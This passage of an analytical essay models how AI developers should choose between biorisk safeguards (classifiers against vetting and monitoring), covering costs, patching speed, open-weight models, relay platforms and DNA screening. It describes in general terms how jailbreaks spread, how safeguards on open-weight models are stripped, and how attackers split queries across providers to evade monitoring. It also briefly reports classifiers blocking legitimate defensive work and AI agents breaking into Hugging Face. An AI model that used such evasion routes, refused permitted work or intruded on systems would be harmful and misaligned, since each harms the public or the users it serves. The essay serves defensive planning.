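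The 20% for experts has some support, though it seems low for a safeguard that people have worked hard on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update on technical safeguards, attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time with prompt injections, which are inputs written to get around a model's safeguards. If each try has the same independent chance, that is about 7% per try. A safeguard that blocks 93% of single tries would therefore stop only about a fifth of attackers who can make 23 tries. The figures come from AI developers and aren't about biology, where some safeguards are stronger. They also apply to anyone who keeps trying, so a patient novice with good methods might do as well as the experts. That would lower X's 90% for novices, which matters more than the 20%.

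Y's numbers could also be wrong in either direction. Suppose Y is a vetting programme that stops all hostile experts except those with credentials. If 80% of hostile experts have credentials, Y stops only 20% of expert harm, the same as X, and X is at least as good as Y against both novices and experts. If only half have credentials, Y stops 50% of expert harm and the crossover ratio is 0.75, so Y is the better choice only if experts add more harm than novices.

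### More attackers with the same mix

If the number of attackers of every kind rises tenfold, so do N and E, and the safeguard that removed more risk before still does. The ranking by risk removed per dollar doesn't change either, since both safeguards now remove ten times as much risk for the same money. On either measure, a developer can choose between them without knowing the total number of attackers.

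The number of attackers does matter if the developer cares about the net benefit, meaning the value of the harm prevented minus the cost of the safeguard. Take two new safeguards with invented costs. X costs $10 million a year and prevents $1 million of harm for each attacker, on average across the mix. Y costs $60 million a year and prevents $1.5 million per attacker. (Here Y removes more risk, unlike in the calculation with Righetti's figures.)

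| Attackers per year | Net benefit of X | Net benefit of Y | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −$5 million | −$52.5 million | neither |
| 20 | $10 million | −$30 million | X |
| 100 | $90 million | $90 million | tie |
| 300 | $290 million | $390 million | Y |

The two safeguards tie at 100 attackers. Y costs $50 million more than X and prevents $500,000 more harm per attacker, so it takes 100 attackers to make up the difference. Below 10 attackers, neither safeguard prevents enough harm to cover its cost.

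X prevents four times as much harm per dollar as Y at every number of attackers, even at 300, where Y leaves society $100 million better off than X does. Harm prevented per dollar is a good guide when the money left over has other good uses. A developer with $60 million that chose X would have $50 million left. At 300 attackers, X would be the better choice only if that $50 million could prevent more than $150 million of harm elsewhere. If the money would go back to shareholders, net benefit is the better measure for society.

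The example assumes that a safeguard's cost doesn't depend on the number of attackers. That is roughly right when attackers are rare, because nearly everyone a classifier refuses or a monitoring system flags is innocent, and their number depends on how many customers the developer has. The assumption becomes less accurate over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update, some evidence suggests that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper compared with building and maintaining them. If X is the safeguard that needs constant repair, its $10 million cost will grow, and the tie will come at fewer than 100 attackers.

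We can put the mix and the number of attackers into one condition. If V is the dollar value of one unit of harm, and C(X) and C(Y) are the yearly costs, X has the higher net benefit when

V × [N(xₙ − yₙ) − E(yₑ − xₑ)] > C(X) − C(Y)

The part in square brackets is the crossover formula from before. If X removes more risk and costs less, the condition is true for any number of attackers. If Y removes more risk and costs more, X is better when attackers are few and Y is better when they are many. So the number of attackers can reverse the ranking only when the safeguard that removes more risk also costs more.

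By Righetti's figures for biology, costs of this size would hardly matter. He estimates that AI in his main scenario would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion, using the US government's figure of roughly $8.75 million per life. (Multiplying his central figures gives about twice as many deaths.) The original X, which stops 90% of novice harm and 20% of expert harm, would prevent about $81 billion of that harm, and the original Y about $52 billion. If X cost $50 million a year more than Y, attackers would have to be nearly 600 times rarer than he thinks before the extra cost outweighed the extra benefit.

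That is much more than the tenfold uncertainty in his intent rates, but the $100 billion also depends on AI being as helpful as the scenario assumes, and it covers every AI system that attackers might use. For a developer with a tenth of the market and a model that gives a tenth of the help, the gap between X and Y would be about $0.3 billion a year if the mix stayed the same. A sixfold drop in the number of attackers would then be enough for a $50 million difference in cost to matter. The cost to legitimate users could be much larger than $50 million for a service that refuses thousands of scientists' questions, and a developer that left out this cost would underestimate how many attackers are needed to justify a strict classifier.

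## Does the ranking survive when attackers adapt?

The crossover calculation assumes that attackers don't change their behaviour when a developer changes its safeguards. Real attackers copy one another's methods, switch to other companies' models, go through middlemen, and sometimes give up or wait. Some of this behaviour favours safeguard X, some favours Y, and some leaves few attacks for either to stop.

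### One person's method can serve everyone

X stops 90% of novice harm but only 20% of expert harm, partly because novices are assumed to be worse at getting past it. That assumption holds only while each novice has to find their own way past X. A universal jailbreak works for anyone who has a copy, so a biology novice with one can get past X as easily as an expert.

If novices with a copy would cause a share m of all novice harm, X stops a share 0.9 − 0.7m of the total. On Righetti's figures, X has to stop 57% of all novice harm to stay ahead of Y, so Y overtakes X once m passes about 47%.

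The size of m depends on how fast the developer patches. Suppose a new general method becomes public every 30 days and works until the developer patches it, and that m is the share of time when some method works. Y prevents 0.026 successful attempts a year at any patching speed.

| Days to patch | Share of the time a method works | Novice harm X stops | Successful attempts X prevents per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
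| 1 | 3% | 88% | 0.039 |
| 7 | 23% | 74% | 0.033 |
| 14 | 47% | 57% | 0.026 |
| 30 | 100% | 20% | 0.010 |

A developer that takes two weeks to patch loses X's whole advantage. The 30-day interval between new methods is invented, and if they appeared weekly, the developer would have only about three days to patch before losing that advantage. Fast patching also works better against people who need a lot of help. Someone who needs three answers can get them all on the one day a method works, while a novice's questions come up over months as the work goes wrong.

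Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer also buys methods on black markets when the price drops below what a novice might pay. This makes sense only if methods are expensive to find. Timm and colleagues found general methods for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58, so a seller could sell one to the developer and find another the same day. The developer also can't buy or patch a method that circulates privately without its knowledge.

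Copying also breaks the rule that the total number of attackers can't change which safeguard removes more risk. Suppose each skilled evader has a 1% chance per year of publishing a general method, which then works all year. With 10 such people, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%, and X stops 83% of novice harm on average. With 100 of them the chance is 63%, X stops only 46%, and Y is better, even if novices and experts have both become ten times as common and the mix is the same. (The people who publish needn't be attackers. Many people look for ways past safeguards out of curiosity or for a bounty.)

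Y is less exposed to copying. A novice can buy or borrow a vetted account, but duplicating an account isn't free, and one ban shuts out everyone who shares it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An attacker who can't get help from a protected model can download an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training stays in the model, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer also can't recall the copies.

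Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. In an interview with RAND, she said that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly trivial. She gave no figures, and she stressed that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards says people have used it to create more than 3,500 modified models, with 13 million downloads, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Hardly any of those downloads can have been by people planning mass harm, but the figures, which are his own, suggest that a novice no longer needs technical skill to get an unprotected model.

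Open-weight models trail the best closed models by several months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its general capability index between January and May 2026, a gap in scores about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

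The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post comparing public and private tests, reports that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tracked models' cyber skills since early 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open-weight ones, have improved but consistently stayed behind American ones.

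The evidence is weakest for biology. AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other fields. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a few months behind closed models on both cyber and biology tasks. SaferAI also found that the model refused none of the risky tasks it was given. Developers often don't test their own models thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of the evaluation practices they propose.

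### What a lag of a few months leaves

If attackers can switch to an open-weight model, a safeguard on a closed model removes only the extra help the closed model gives over the best open-weight one. In the uplift model, the lowest chance of success is then the chance with an open-weight model, not the chance with no AI.

Suppose the risk that AI adds has grown steadily over two years, from nothing to the level in Righetti's main scenario. An open-weight model seven months behind would then add 17/24 (71%) of that risk, and one four months behind would add 83%. The table shows how much risk X and Y still prevent if every blocked attacker switches to the open-weight model.

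| Best open-weight model | Share of AI's added risk a closed model's safeguards can affect | X prevents per year | Y prevents per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None available | 100% | 0.040 | 0.026 |
| 7 months behind | 29% | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 4 months behind | 17% | 0.007 | 0.004 |

X stays ahead because both safeguards lose the same proportion of their value, but its lead shrinks while its running cost stays the same. For the developer with a tenth of the market and a model that gives a tenth of the help, a four-month lag cuts X's advantage over Y from about $300 million a year to about $50 million. That would only just cover the extra $50 million that X costs in the earlier comparison.

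Switching to a weaker model probably reduces a novice's chance of success by a larger proportion than an expert's. In Sharma and colleagues' step model, an unprotected model gives an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at each step. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the best open-weight model gives 90%. A novice who needs help with 50 steps then has a 0.5% chance of finishing instead of 7.7%, while a trained biologist who needs help with 3 steps has a 73% chance instead of 86%. The proportional drop is 93% for the novice and 15% for the biologist.

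Those percentages are upper limits, because attackers can switch to open-weight models. Classifiers that cut the novice's chance of success 36,000-fold cut it only about 15-fold once the novice can switch. Even a perfect safeguard on the closed model lowers the biologist's chance by no more than 15%, so Y's 70% against experts becomes about 10%. If we scale down X and Y in this way, Y overtakes X only when experts would cause about five times as much harm as novices, compared with 0.8 times before. Open-weight models therefore shift the ranking towards X, because the attackers Y is best at stopping need the closed model least.

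AISI's results partly fit this. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks but up to seven months behind on long simulated attacks, where it kept pace with a closed model for 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. A small disadvantage at each step might well add up to this larger gap. But AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence, and can't tell whether the model lacked cyber skill or the ability to plan for so long.

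If the open-weight model were as good as the closed one, neither safeguard would remove any risk. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, another forum post, gives a very rough estimate of perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year from open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. That is about eight times Righetti's figure for all AI in his main scenario. The post's author still would not campaign against releasing such models, because he expects them to reduce larger risks later, particularly losing control of AI. Both estimates are guesses, but no safeguard on a closed model could prevent any of the deaths caused by open-weight models.

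Progress could also come in jumps. AISI measured unusually large gains in cyber ability from two closed models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It says its lag figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. After a jump like that, a closed model's safeguards keep nearly all their value until an open-weight model catches up. Tamper-resistant safeguards would help more, but Guerra doubts anyone will manage to build them.

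Defenders also turn to open-weight models when safeguards are strict. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on Claude models had misclassified the work as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

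### Platforms that pass refused requests on

Switching models takes some effort, but a middleman can do it for the attacker. The virologists' platform that Anthropic banned automatically sent prompts Claude rejected to models with more permissive safeguards, according to Business Standard. A customer of such a platform gets each answer from the best model that will give it, without needing to know anything about safeguards.

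One developer's strict safeguards then deny attackers only the advantage its model has over the next one that will answer. A strict cyber classifier on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may mostly push attackers to Grok 4.5, which Timm and colleagues found much easier to get past. For biology, where Grok 4.5 held up better, attackers would probably turn to an open-weight model.

At the company that runs the strict model, relays weaken identity checks and monitoring more than classifiers. An identity check covers whoever opened the account, and that is the platform's operator, not the virologist. In monitoring, a dozen customers look like one strange user. A classifier is applied to the request itself, so it works no matter who sends it. Anthropic's classifier worked when the chikungunya application came through this platform.

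Detection also gets harder when an attacker divides the work between providers. In the earlier example, nine suspicious conversations made it more likely than not that a user was an attacker. If the attacker spreads them over three companies, each company sees only three, which puts the odds that the user is an attacker at 1 to 9,600. The companies would have to pool their records to recover the evidence, as RAND's analysts recommend. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises their reasoning: someone who tries several models and several suppliers of genetic material leaves ambiguous signs that look worrying when combined, and no single organisation can build the system to combine them. If companies built one together, Y would regain much of what it loses to relays.

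### People who give up and people who wait

The comparisons so far assume that attackers keep trying. A safeguard might instead deter some people from trying at all, which would reduce the base rate. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) relies on deterrence for the strongest attackers, and three of its nine recommended measures aim to deter attacks through early warning, rapid response and identifying who was responsible. Guerra says that this layer "might" slow down a state programme. The strategy addresses attacks at least ten times as bad as COVID-19, and there is no record of such attacks from which to measure a deterrent effect.

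Y could still rank above X if it deterred enough attackers. In Righetti's AI scenario, before counting any deterrence, about 0.057 attempts succeed each year with no safeguards, 0.017 with X and 0.031 with Y. If X deterred nobody, Y would have to deter about 45% of would-be attackers to match it. That is a lot to expect from account monitoring, which deters only people who know about it and believe it works.

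X may also deter people by making an attack seem hopeless. Righetti assumes that intent doubles among people without PhDs, and that doubling accounts for about half of the risk that AI adds among novices. If a strict classifier convinced novices that AI wouldn't help, that half would disappear before any of them tested the classifier. An unprotected model that anyone can download weakens this deterrent, because a novice can be sure of getting some answers from it.

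An attacker who fears that Anthropic will report them to the police can switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no provider keeps logs, instead of giving up the attack. The provider then loses its chance to notice them, and the police lose evidence that might have identified them afterwards. If most attackers react this way, a stronger threat of reporting could reduce the number of attackers a provider catches without reducing the number of attacks.

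Other attackers will wait for a better open-weight model. A lag of 4 to 7 months may not outlast them, even though Righetti estimates that only about a quarter of the people who have put in one month would last four, and one in seven would last seven. His estimates describe effort, and waiting takes none. Someone who would abandon laboratory work after six weeks might wait half a year and then start again. A safeguard that only postpones attempts reduces their number in the first year but leaves later years much the same.

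The delay still helps if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which organisations with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. But the fixes can also help attackers. In an October 2026 study, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders in biology need more than a few months; RAND expects some of the measures it recommends to take years to build.

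### Should the number of attackers be an input at all?

These changes all point to a general objection to the method, which the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised in 2008 against the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. American officials were using the formula to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Threat is the chance that someone attacks, vulnerability the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence the damage. The uplift model has the same structure. Cox argued that intelligent attackers choose targets and methods in light of the defences, so threat depends on vulnerability. Estimating the three separately and then multiplying them ignores this dependence.

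Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight attackers use a closed model with a 10% chance of success each, and two use an open-weight model with an 8% chance each. That gives 0.96 expected successes. A safeguard then cuts the chance of success with the closed model to 1%. If the threat is treated as fixed, so that attackers don't react, the safeguard prevents 0.72 expected successes, or 75% of the total. If the eight attackers notice and switch to the open-weight model, all ten have an 8% chance, and the safeguard prevents 0.16, or 17%.

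Cox's remedy was for the defender to predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then pick the defence that leaves the least harm after that response. This suits ransomware gangs and intelligence agencies, which can compare options and change plans, better than lone individuals, many of whom would quit within weeks and few of whom would compare the available AI models first. It also requires knowing what attackers want, what they know about the safeguards and what else they could do. Researchers know less about these things than about how many attackers there are.

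A fixed-attacker calculation can still show which assumptions matter, without a full theory of attackers' behaviour. The figures of 47% for copied methods and 45% for deterrence came from changing one number at a time in the static formula. From them, a developer can see that a leaked method could plausibly reverse the ranking, while deterrence would have to be implausibly strong to do so.

But this works only for assumptions that are in the formula. If experts estimating the risk that would exist without the developer's assistant imagine a world without AI, rather than one where a slightly worse model is free to download, they will overstate how much every safeguard reduces risk. Varying the other inputs would not reveal the mistake.

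## How should safeguards be chosen when the attacker mix is unknown?

AI developers already choose safeguards without knowing who will attack. They specify a kind of attacker in a safety policy and prepare safeguards for when a model could help that attacker.

### The attackers that developers assume

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives a novice ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") real help in making known threats. It reaches Critical when it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or make a biological threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two similar thresholds, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the documents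 it publishes about new models.

| Threshold | Assumed attacker | Threat | What crossing it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI High | Someone with a basic technical background in the field | Known | Misuse safeguards before release, and security controls |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals or groups with, for example, an undergraduate STEM degree | Known | Classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and other testing, and security controls |
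| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Mostly novel | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Novel, and as bad as COVID-19 or worse | CB-1 protections or stronger, covering more uses, plus advice to policymakers on early detection |

A developer that plans only for novices in effect assumes that AI adds no harm through experts, and will always favour safeguard X (90% against novices, 20% against experts). If it plans only for expert teams, it assumes that AI adds no harm through novices, and will always favour Y (50% against novices, 70% against experts).

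Neither company ranks its safeguards, though. OpenAI lets its staff address each route to harm by arguing that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Anthropic commits to the whole CB-1 package whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. For CB-2 it recommends that the industry meet a much higher standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone.

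An expert who wants to make a known virus falls between the two thresholds. Every PhD in Righetti's model fits this description. On his central figures, PhDs account for 12% of the risk that AI adds. Their share rises to 58% if 3 in every million of them would try each year, which is the top of his range. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, the company assessed that Mythos Preview "saves even experts substantial time". A classifier built to stop novices also applies to PhDs, but its developer may never test how well it works against them.

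The thresholds also don't specify what share of novices AI must enable. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that High could mean 0.01% or 100%. In Righetti's AI scenario, about 1.2 STEM graduates start an attempt each year. After allowing for practical obstacles, one would succeed about every 32,000 years if AI enabled 0.01% of them, and about every three years if it enabled them all.

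Companies can also revise the attacker they assume. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The old wording referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording concerns whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the old wording may have better fitted a team that has good biologists and only wants to work faster.

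OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds don't specify an attacker's skill. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Leaving out skill makes sense when the AI carries out most of an attack, but the thresholds then don't indicate whether the people using it are amateurs or professionals, which affects how much vetting would help. These definitions may not last, because OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

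Companies have a good argument for specifying the attacker in advance. They can test what a model lets a biology student do, but not how many biology students want to cause an epidemic. A threshold also forces them to prepare before anyone has attacked.

The baseline is harder to defend. OpenAI measures how much a model helps attackers compared with the tools available in 2021, and for CB-2 Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Those baselines work for judging whether a capability is dangerous, but they overstate how much help a safeguard takes away when attackers can download a model that is a few months behind. OpenAI does allow itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to say so publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that overall risk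 wouldn't meaningfully rise.

### Choosing by regret

A developer who doesn't know the attacker mix can write down several and work out how badly each safeguard could do. Regret is how many more successful attempts the best safeguard would have removed than the chosen one. The table gives successful attempts per thousand years under Righetti's AI scenario, the same scenario with PhDs ten times as willing to try, and a scenario in which AI raises STEM graduates' success rate only to 2% and other people's to 0.2%.

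| Scenario | X removes | Y removes | Regret from choosing X | Regret from choosing Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central figures | 39.8 | 25.7 | 0 | 14.1 |
| PhD intent at 3 per million | 50.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 | 0 |
| AI helps novices little | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

A developer that wants to minimize its worst-case regret should choose X, whose worst-case regret is 13.0 against Y's 14.1. This narrow advantage would reverse if the second scenario put PhD intent at 3.2 per million instead of 3. That is a 7% change in a rate that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

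The rule is attractive because it doesn't require probabilities, but choosing which scenarios to include is also a judgment about probability. Three per million is the upper end of Righetti's 90% interval, so he gives about a 5% chance that the true rate is higher, yet the rule gives that scenario the same weight as his central one.

If the developer instead gives the three scenarios chances of 60%, 10% and 30%, X prevents an average of 31.1 successful attempts per thousand years and Y prevents 24.0. If the other two scenarios keep their two-to-one ratio, Y has the higher average only when the high-intent scenario's chance is above about 42%.

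Measuring regret as a proportion also favours X. In its worst scenario, X removes 20% less risk than the best choice, while Y removes 36% less in its worst. This is because the high-intent scenario has more total risk, so a 13-point gap there is a smaller share of the achievable reduction. A developer that cares about lives should probably use the absolute numbers, but the choice then depends mostly on the most dangerous scenario someone thought to include.

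### What does the second safeguard add?

Most developers will use X and Y together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard", though it is mostly about controlling the models themselves. If X and Y fail independently, together they stop 95% of novice harm and 76% of expert harm. The next table shows how much harm the pair removes, again per thousand years, and how much each safeguard adds to the other. The last column assumes complete overlap, meaning that whichever safeguard is weaker against a group stops only people the stronger one would also stop.

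| Scenario | Both, if independent | Y added to X | X added to Y | Both, with complete overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central figures | 45.3 | 5.5 | 19.7 | 42.8 |
| PhD intent at 3 per million | 86.6 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 80.8 |
| AI helps novices little | 10.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 10.1 |

For a developer that already has good classifiers, vetting and detection may prevent either 3.7 or 35.9 attempts per thousand years. Assuming high PhD intent instead of the central figures raises the value of Y more than sixfold but hardly changes the value of X. So uncertainty about PhDs mainly affects how much to spend on Y.

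Assuming that safeguards fail independently is optimistic, partly because people who are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others. Suppose half of hostile experts are careful and half are careless. X stops 5% of the careful ones and 35% of the careless ones, and Y stops 45% and 95%. The averages are still 20% and 70%. Even if the safeguards fail independently within each half, the pair stops about 72% of expert harm, instead of the 76% expected if they failed independently across all experts. Adding X to Y then increases the share of expert harm stopped by about 2 percentage points instead of 6.

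Developers also create some of the overlap themselves. Anthropic's policy includes "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". An older plan that Anthropic (2026) still publishes describes vetting as a compensating control for partners who need looser safeguards. A hostile scientist who passes the vetting therefore faces weaker classifiers or none, so X adds little against the experts whom Y misses. Detection has a similar problem if it depends on classifier logs, because someone who fools the classifier may not show up in them.

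A mistake can also remove a layer for everyone on a channel at once. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the lapse may have added little risk. But testing the classifiers could not have revealed the lapse, because they weren't running.

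A second safeguard helps with lapses like this one. On the central figures, if a mistake turned X off for one month a year, a developer relying on X alone would prevent 3.3 fewer attempts per thousand years. The reduction would be 1.6 if Y were also running and could work without X.

The last column of the table suggests that the argument for using both safeguards doesn't depend on the safeguards being independent. Even if they overlap completely, the pair does better than either alone in every scenario, because X is strong against novices and Y is strong against experts. On the central figures, however, the gain over X alone is only 3.0, so a developer with a limited budget might reasonably spend the money on patching X faster.

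### Defences outside the AI system

RAND's 2026 strategy covers more than safeguards on the AI model. Its nine measures aim to manage access to information, keep materials from attackers, detect misuse early, and respond to and trace attacks quickly enough to deter them. Refusal training, classifiers and access controls serve the first aim, and provider-side detection mostly serves the third. Steph Guerra, who led the work, told RAND that any single measure can be circumvented, so a strategy has to put obstacles along the attacker's whole path. As a precedent for access controls, she pointed to human genome data that isn't public but that researchers can use under managed access.

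The main way to keep materials from attackers is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the US think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint, since almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it and only a few companies and countries supply complex sequences. It estimates that about 80% of providers would have to screen orders to reduce risk meaningfully. Incomplete coverage can work as long as attackers can't tell which providers screen. If they can, they could order from the remaining 20%.

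Unlike X and Y, screening also stops people who never used AI or who used an open-weight model. Suppose, for illustration, that it stops half of all attempts that would otherwise succeed, whoever makes them.

| Scenario | X removes | Y removes | Screening removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central figures | 39.8 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| PhD intent at 3 per million | 50.7 | 63.7 | 82.7 |
| AI helps novices little | 7.1 | 7.5 | 10.2 |

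Screening is the best of the three safeguards in two of the three scenarios, although it stops a smaller share of novices than X and a smaller share of experts than Y. If all attackers could switch to an open-weight model four months behind, X would fall to about 7 on the central figures and Y to about 4, while screening would stay at 28.

Adding screening to the comparison also reverses the order of X and Y under the regret rule. X's worst regret becomes 32.0 and Y's becomes 19.0, so Y now looks safer, even though neither has changed. This sensitivity to the list of options is a known weakness of choosing by regret, and it makes the rule a poor way to settle a close call. An AI company can't order DNA suppliers to screen, so it could leave screening out and choose X. It could also include screening because it could lobby for a screening law, then choose Y if the lobbying failed.

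The 50% figure may also be too generous. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening, just as open models can escape company oversight, and concludes that no single intervention closes these gaps. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) also recommends a mix of measures, including classifiers on specialised biological design tools and better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment.

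### Forecasts of how much safeguards would help

Experts have estimated the combined effect of several of these defences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. This is presumably the same survey that Righetti used for intent.

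The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against evasion and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

The result can't rank the safeguards, because the published summary gives figures only for the measures combined. The experts' answers would look the same whether DNA screening or classifiers provided nearly all the benefit. Respondents weighed neither vetting nor account monitoring, so nothing in the package corresponds to Y. The package also required frontier models to be closed-weight. Companies keep releasing capable open-weight models, so the 0.4% figure applies under a stricter rule than the real one.

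The respondents also underestimated how fast AI was improving. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert had put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI reached that level, up from 0.3%. People who underestimated the models might also overestimate how well safeguards hold up against people using those models, though the forecasting error doesn't prove them wrong about safeguards.

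### What should developers measure first?

A measurement is useful to the extent that it could change the choice, and the earlier figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If the three scenarios have probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, a developer that didn't know which was true would choose X and prevent an average of 31.1 attempts per thousand years. If it could find out before choosing, it would prevent an average of 32.5. Learning the attacker mix perfectly would therefore prevent 1.4 more attempts per thousand years, an improvement of about 5%.

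Suppose the developer knows that the central figures are right but isn't sure how well X works. X is equally likely to perform as assumed or to be vulnerable to a single method of evasion that works on everything. In the second case, it stops 40% of novice harm and 34% of expert harm, preventing 19.2 units of harm in total. Choosing X without testing it would prevent 29.5 units on average. Testing X first, and switching to Y if X failed, would prevent 32.7. The gain of 3.2 is more than twice the gain from knowing the attacker mix. The probabilities are invented, but testing a classifier is also much easier than surveying potential attackers.

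Anthropic has done part of this by building an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers and comparing it with bug bounties it had run between April and September 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In October it declared that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding everything that hundreds of bounty participants could find together. The system should help Anthropic find weaknesses before skilled attackers do. The comparison doesn't show how long a biology novice would take to get past the classifiers, but Anthropic could estimate that by giving the system only the methods a newcomer could find in public.

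Patching speed would also be worth publishing, since slow patching can erase X's lead over Y. OpenAI lists the time to patch a known method among the ways it might assess its safeguards. It also lists how many accounts testers can open without detection, which would help estimate how well bans work. For access based on trust, its only listed test is to widen the group of users gradually and watch for abuse. That wouldn't measure how many hostile insiders a vetting programme admits, so someone would have to test the vetting itself, for instance by hiring people to apply with false credentials.

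These tests are about the safeguards. To learn about the attackers, a developer deciding how much to spend on Y would benefit most from a laboratory trial of AI with trained biologists, because the harm AI adds through experts accounts for nearly all of the variation in what Y adds to X.

### The case against using these numbers

Some researchers think the estimates are too weak to guide decisions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise threat models. It also calls for analysis of the whole chain from idea to attack, including materials, skills and laboratories, instead of tests of what models know. Righetti's model covers the whole chain but relies mostly on judgments. Guerra says it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk", so researchers rely on snapshots.

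The estimates don't fit together well either. The surveyed experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Righetti's model, with his central intent rates and no doubling, gives about 7% if half of all non-PhDs with the means could make a virus. Definitions may explain part of the difference, since his epidemics start at 10,000 deaths and the survey's non-experts may be a narrower group. But the survey's intent rates for non-experts were higher than his, which should have made its risk estimate higher. If the same sort of people can give answers that disagree this much, a calculation based on either set could be off by a factor of five even before considering safeguards.

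The share of harm a safeguard stops may differ between products. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, notes that a measure's effectiveness may depend on the model and how the developer releases it. X might stop 90% of novice harm in a chat service but much less in a product that lets customers build their own software on the model. A company that computes its own regret table also chooses the inputs, and it has an interest in finding that the cheaper safeguard is good enough.

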